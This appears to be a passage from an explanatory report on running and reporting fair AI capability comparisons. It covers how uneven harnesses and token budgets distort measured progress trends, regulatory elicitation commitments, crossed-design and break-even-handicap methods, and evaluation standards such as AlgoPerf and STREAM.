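Other experiments make it less likely that Epoch AI's setup was the main problem. The company Prime Intellect had Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models improve a clearly measured training task. Agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, and the company suspected they were concentrating too much on existing work, so this time it removed their internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The setup may explain some of the shortfall in Epoch AI's trial,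 but there is no evidence yet that it explains most of it.

### How uneven testing bends a trend

Under-elicitation can also distort estimates of how fast AI is improving, but only if the proportional error differs between older and newer models. If every model's time horizon is underestimated by half, the estimated growth rate stays the same.

Suppose the true horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years, which is four doublings, or one every six months. If a poor harness halves only the older model's measured horizon, the measured horizon grows from 30 minutes to 16 hours, which is five doublings, or one every 4.8 months. If the harness halves only the newer model's measured horizon, the growth is from 1 hour to 8 hours, which is three doublings, or one every eight months.

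AISI's cyber results show how large the distortion could be. Its estimates are for an 80% success rate, and they cover one recent model and the current frontier at two token budgets. Comparing them in every combination gives:

| Budget for the weaker model | Budget for the frontier | Measured horizons | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 40 minutes → 2 hours | 3-fold |
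| 50 million | 50 million | 4 hours → 14 hours | 3.5-fold |
| 2.5 million | 50 million | 40 minutes → 14 hours | 21-fold |
| 50 million | 2.5 million | 4 hours → 2 hours | Falls by half |

These are rough estimates, but mixing the budgets clearly matters far more than which budget the evaluator chooses for both.

The size of a shared token budget can still affect the trend. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, and a small budget hides that improvement. The steeper trend isn't a sign of unfair testing, because every model had the same budget.

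When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, it could measure the effect of changing the harness. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. Going by these two models alone, the horizon doubled 5.0 times between them on the old software and 5.5 times on the new, which would shorten the doubling time by about a tenth. The uncertainty is large, however, and when METR (2026) ran three models on its updated tasks, the old and new software gave nearly the same results.

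METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell much more, from 165 to 131 days, but mainly because METR had changed the tasks. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. An evaluator who improves a harness often can't give older models the same advantage.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to eliciting a model's capabilities well enough that they are unlikely to underestimate it. Their tests must match what realistic misusers could get out of the model and how the company expects people to use it, including with similar tools and harnesses. Evaluation teams must have enough computing resources, including for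 long runs and repeats.

Developers' policies contain similar commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) calls for testing with the most capable system settings and the best available harnesses. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy told testers to consider what realistic attackers could add, such as a harness, further training and expert prompts. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) says the company's evaluators try to equip a model with suitable harnesses and other additions, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with it.

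None of these documents sets a minimum number of tokens or attempts. A fixed number would soon be out of date, but without one, a developer and a regulator can disagree about whether a test was thorough enough. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and justify their assumptions, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They argue that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well.

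METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max listed the assurances METR had relied on, including OpenAI's statement that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR said it had not independently verified them.

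## How to run and report a fair capability comparison

The disputes over AlphaZero, new optimizers and launch tables had different causes, but evaluators could have prevented most of them by making a few decisions before the test. The steps below are in the order an evaluator would take them, and each addresses a mistake from a real comparison.

1. State the exact claim, including the versions of both systems, the task, the conditions and the result that would count against it. OpenAI Five, for example, beat the world champions only in a reduced version of Dota 2.
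2. Choose a same-conditions or a best-against-best comparison, or run both. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to swap places on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness. An evaluator who sees the scores before choosing can pick the winner.
3. Let the baseline's makers or experienced users configure it. Stockfish's developers objected to its settings within days of the 2017 match and could have corrected them beforehand. If the makers decline, the evaluator can copy settings from a competition the baseline entered, as DeepMind did for the rerun.
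4. Give both sides the same budget for tuning and for the test itself, and record what each one really used. The AutoML program Orcetra, for example, typically ran for twice its time limit. Hours alone can also be a poor measure of effort. When Pincha and colleagues retuned a physics network, its 12-hour limit allowed 596 passes through the training data on one task and only four on another.
5. Rerun the old system in the new setup instead of copying its published score. If the gain is small, repeat the test on a second machine. Chen found that the same settings made a language-model server 17% faster on one machine but only 0.5% faster on another of the same type.
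6. Fix the test questions, the number of runs and the stopping rule in advance. Suppose two systems are equally good, and an evaluator checks for a significant lead after each of ten equal batches, stopping as soon as one appears. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% will then find a false lead about 19% of the time.
7. Read the logs to check that the test worked. In Chen's experiments, a default length limit cut off 97.3% of 148 model replies, which made the model look incapable. The scores gave no sign of the fault, but the log of model calls did.
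8. Publish the settings, the logs and every configuration tried. Otherwise readers can't tell a method that worked the first time from the best of 294 attempts.

Tuning also requires questions that are not in the final test. As a rough guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70 to 80% of the total and keeping 20 to 30% for the final score. On a 30-question mathematics competition, that would leave six to nine questions for the final score, each worth 11 to 17 percentage points. An evaluator with so few questions should tune on a different test.

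*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* describes a way to get more out of a limited set of questions. Zhang and colleagues search over prompts, freeze a shortlist of the best candidates, and then take a set of questions that the search never used. They split this set many times, each time using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and average the results. Because no question is used for both weighting and scoring in the same split, a prompt's score isn't inflated by a chance fit to the questions used to weight it.

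### The crossed design

Companies often release a new model and a new harness together, so a comparison with the previous product changes both at once. A crossed design tests both models in both harnesses. These invented scores are percentages of tasks solved:

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| New model | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| Gain from the model | 15 | 23 | |

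The announcement would compare 75 with 40 and report a gain of 35 points. Each of the four scores adds something:

- The old model in the old harness is the starting point. Running it again also checks the published score. If the rerun gave 46 instead of 40, something about the test would have changed.
- The old model in the new harness shows how much users could have gained without a new model.
- The new model in the old harness shows how much the new model adds by itself.
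- The new model in the new harness is the product that the company is announcing.

The new model adds 15 points in the old harness and 23 in the new one. The difference is called the interaction:

**(75 − 52) − (55 − 40) = 8**

The headline gain of 35 points therefore consists of 15 from changing only the model, 12 from changing only the harness, and 8 that appear only when both change. The data give no basis for assigning those 8 points to the model or to the harness, so the new model adds 15 to 23 points, depending on the harness. Splitting the 8 points evenly would credit the model with 19 points and the harness with 16, but that split is only a convention and is less accurate than the range.

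A positive interaction could mean that the new model's training taught it to use something that only the new harness provides, such as summaries of long conversations. If the old model had scored 70 in the new harness, the new model would add only 5 points there, and the interaction would be negative, at −10. In that case, the new harness might be making up for a weakness that the new model no longer has. Scores near 100% can also make the interaction negative, because they leave the better model little room to score higher.

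Estimates of interactions are imprecise because they combine the errors of four scores. With 400 tasks and independent errors, the 95% interval for the model's gain in the new harness would be about 17 to 29 points. The interval for the interaction would be about −1 to 17, so there might be no interaction. Running the same tasks in all four combinations usually narrows both intervals, since a hard task tends to lower every score.

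Of the four scores in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, only GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the semi-private games in its provider's harness was missing. Evaluators should run such tests before companies withdraw old models.

### The break-even handicap

An evaluator can't test every possible baseline, but can calculate how much stronger the baseline would have to be for the claim to fail. This break-even handicap is the gap in points for test scores, and the speedup itself for a speedup.

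The size of the correction needed to erase a lead is more useful when compared with the size of known corrections. Microsoft's MAI-DxO led physicians without reference materials by 61 points, and access to references closed 14 points of the gap. Physicians would have needed more than four times as much help to catch up, so the claim doesn't depend on exactly which references they had. The structural design model OAT had a published speedup of 134 times, which Yang and Wang's corrections reduced by a factor of about 39. OAT kept a small lead, but a system with a published speedup of 24 times would have been slower than its baseline after corrections of that size.

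A report can also express the handicap in tuning trials. Suppose a new method scores 78 and the baseline averages 72 over randomly chosen settings, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The baseline then needs a score two standard deviations above its average to match the new method. If its scores are normally distributed, the best of about 27 trials will, on average, be that high. A claim based on 200 trials for the new method and one for the baseline would therefore be fragile. If 72 were instead the baseline's best score from 200 trials, more of the same search would add little, and the claim would be much safer.

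Another approach is to weaken the new system until it only matches the baseline, as DeepMind did by cutting AlphaZero's thinking time. This can give a different answer from strengthening the baseline, because extra time usually helps less and less. For example, cutting the new system's time to a tenth might erase its lead, even though the baseline would need 30 times its normal time to catch up.

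Whether a handicap is large depends on the field. In nine of the ten comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim repeated, the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original, enough to erase an 80-fold speedup. A small handicap doesn't refute a claim, since there may be no better baseline.

### How much effort each kind of claim needs

A claim of progress requires equal effort on the new system and the baseline, but that effort can be small. Giving each five tuning trials can be a fair test, as long as the evaluator says that the result applies to people who tune that little.

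To claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators need to test it with the strongest elicitation that a realistic user could manage. It doesn't matter whether a rival model had the same setup. Evaluators also need a margin for techniques they missed or that someone invents after release. Here the break-even handicap applies in reverse, as the improvement that would take the model over the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% of tasks and the model solves 20% in the best available setup. If later improvements in harnesses and budgets have added up to 25 points for similar models, this one could plausibly reach 45%. That leaves a margin of only 5 points, so a cautious developer would apply the safeguards anyway.

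Some danger tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already have, such as internet search. The people without the model are the baseline. Denying them a search engine would make the model look more dangerous than it is, while giving the other group no practice with the model could hide a real danger. In November 2026, the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on these studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

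A comparison meant to inform a purchase should use production settings, meaning the version, safeguards, tools and price that the buyer will get. The International Network warns that companies hosting the same model can set different limits on text length or run it at lower numerical precision. Buyers should therefore test the service they plan to use, preferably on their own work.

A score obtained after three months of specialist elicitation may be the right evidence for a safety decision, but it would mislead a customer whose staff will type ordinary requests. Basing the safety decision on a score from ordinary product use would be a worse mistake.

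### What existing standards require

The strictest tuning rules come from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for the algorithms that train neural networks. Entrants compete to reach a set level of performance fastest on the same hardware. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) set out two versions of the rules. With external tuning, each entrant supplies a range of settings, and the organizers try a few of them on each task and count the fastest. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), the organizers run five trials, repeat the whole process five times, and take the median. With self-tuning, the entrant gets no separate trials, and time the algorithm spends looking for settings counts toward its result.

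In the latest results, the standard method, AdamW, performed well when people who wanted to win configured it. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 self-tuning entries on nine tasks. Each entry had to use the same configuration for every task, apart from the number of examples it processed at once. Schedule-Free AdamW, a variant of AdamW, came first. The runner-up was nominally a newer optimizer, AdEMAMix, but its settings made it effectively a well-tuned AdamW. It finished ahead of the other 11 entries, including two versions of Muon.

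The REFORMS checklist, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, asks scientists who use machine learning to describe their tuning and justify their baselines, but it doesn't set a tuning budget.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. For full credit on elicitation, a developer must describe the prompts, tools and harness in detail, along with limits such as the maximum number of tokens. The report should also give results under other test conditions or state that nobody tried any. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a bad test could score well if the report describes it clearly.

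NIST's main document on the subject, AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST announced it as voluntary guidance in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until the end of March. By early December, NIST had not listed a final version among its updates. The International Network's document builds on the draft and gives more detail about elicitation. Under its guidance, scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

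| Standard | Applies to | Requirements for a comparison | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoPerf | Training algorithms | Same hardware, targets and tuning budget | Work that entrants do before submitting |
| REFORMS | Science that uses machine learning | An account of tuning and a justification of the baselines | Equal tuning budgets |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological tests in developers' reports | Details of the human baseline, or another point of comparison | Quality of the test itself |
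| International Network | Automated tests of language models | Same scoring, separate tuning and test questions, and a record of the settings tried | How to divide effort between competing models |

Only AlgoPerf enforces equal tuning budgets for both sides during the test. The others mostly help readers notice unequal effort, and only if developers follow them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that none of three leading developers fully described elicitation in their reports or stated what result would have proved their conclusions wrong.

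That study also shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one answer per question. When the test's makers later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and the makers had not yet published their recommended method, but readers of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress from o1 to o3.

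Reporting is poor outside safety tests as well. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, though some of the missing settings may be available in places the collection didn't cover. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Reuel and colleagues argue that evaluators rarely adopt forms they have to fill in by hand, so the study's system extracts the details automatically.

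### Cost, secrecy and neutrality

A crossed design takes four sets of runs instead of two, and repeating them multiplies the cost again. ARC Prize did not retest older models after changing its instructions because of the cost. The International Network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

If an evaluator can add only one run, it should usually test the old model in the new harness, since this shows how much users could have gained from the setup alone. A random sample of tasks may be enough. With 100 tasks per score, the margin of error on a difference is up to about 14 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 35-point advance from a small one but too large to settle a 3-point lead. Tuning a baseline can also take little compute, since the first few trials usually help most.

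Secrecy is harder to get around because companies won't release their models' weights, and publishing complete logs could reveal private test questions or dangerous instructions. STREAM lets developers leave sensitive details out of a report if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement. The same arrangement could work for ordinary comparisons, with an outside evaluator running both systems and publishing logs for a few retired questions. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator had enough time and access.

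A more basic objection is that no configuration is neutral, whether the systems share a setup or each gets its own. Even AlgoPerf's ranking depends on where its organizers set the targets. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the better version of Muon rose from sixth place to first when they made every target 12% easier. It had narrowly missed the original targets on many tasks, and AlgoPerf gives no credit for a near miss.

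The objection is correct, but some comparisons are less arbitrary than others. An evaluator can test several reasonable configurations and see whether the conclusion holds in all of them. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Sol does. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 appears to lead the other in every configuration, so an evaluator should report that neither leads in general.

To settle which configurations are reasonable, each side could nominate one before the test, and the evaluator could run both systems in both configurations. To exclude setups built for the benchmark, the evaluator could accept only those available to ordinary customers, as ARC Prize's co-founder proposed for provider harnesses. If each system wins only in the configuration its own side chose, the results don't support the claim of a general advance.

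### Questions for a reader facing a headline

Most readers can't rerun a test, but they can often answer some of these questions from the announcement and its footnotes:

- What exactly did the new system beat, and was anything stronger available at the time?
- Who configured the baseline, and did they have any reason to make it perform well?
- Did both sides get the same time, tools and number of attempts? If not, did each get the setup that suits it best?
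- Did someone measure the old score again for this comparison, or copy it from an earlier one?
- Is the lead larger than the variation between repeated runs?
- How much better would the baseline have to be for the claim to fail, and have simple fixes produced gains that large before?
- Has anyone without a stake in the result been able to check it?
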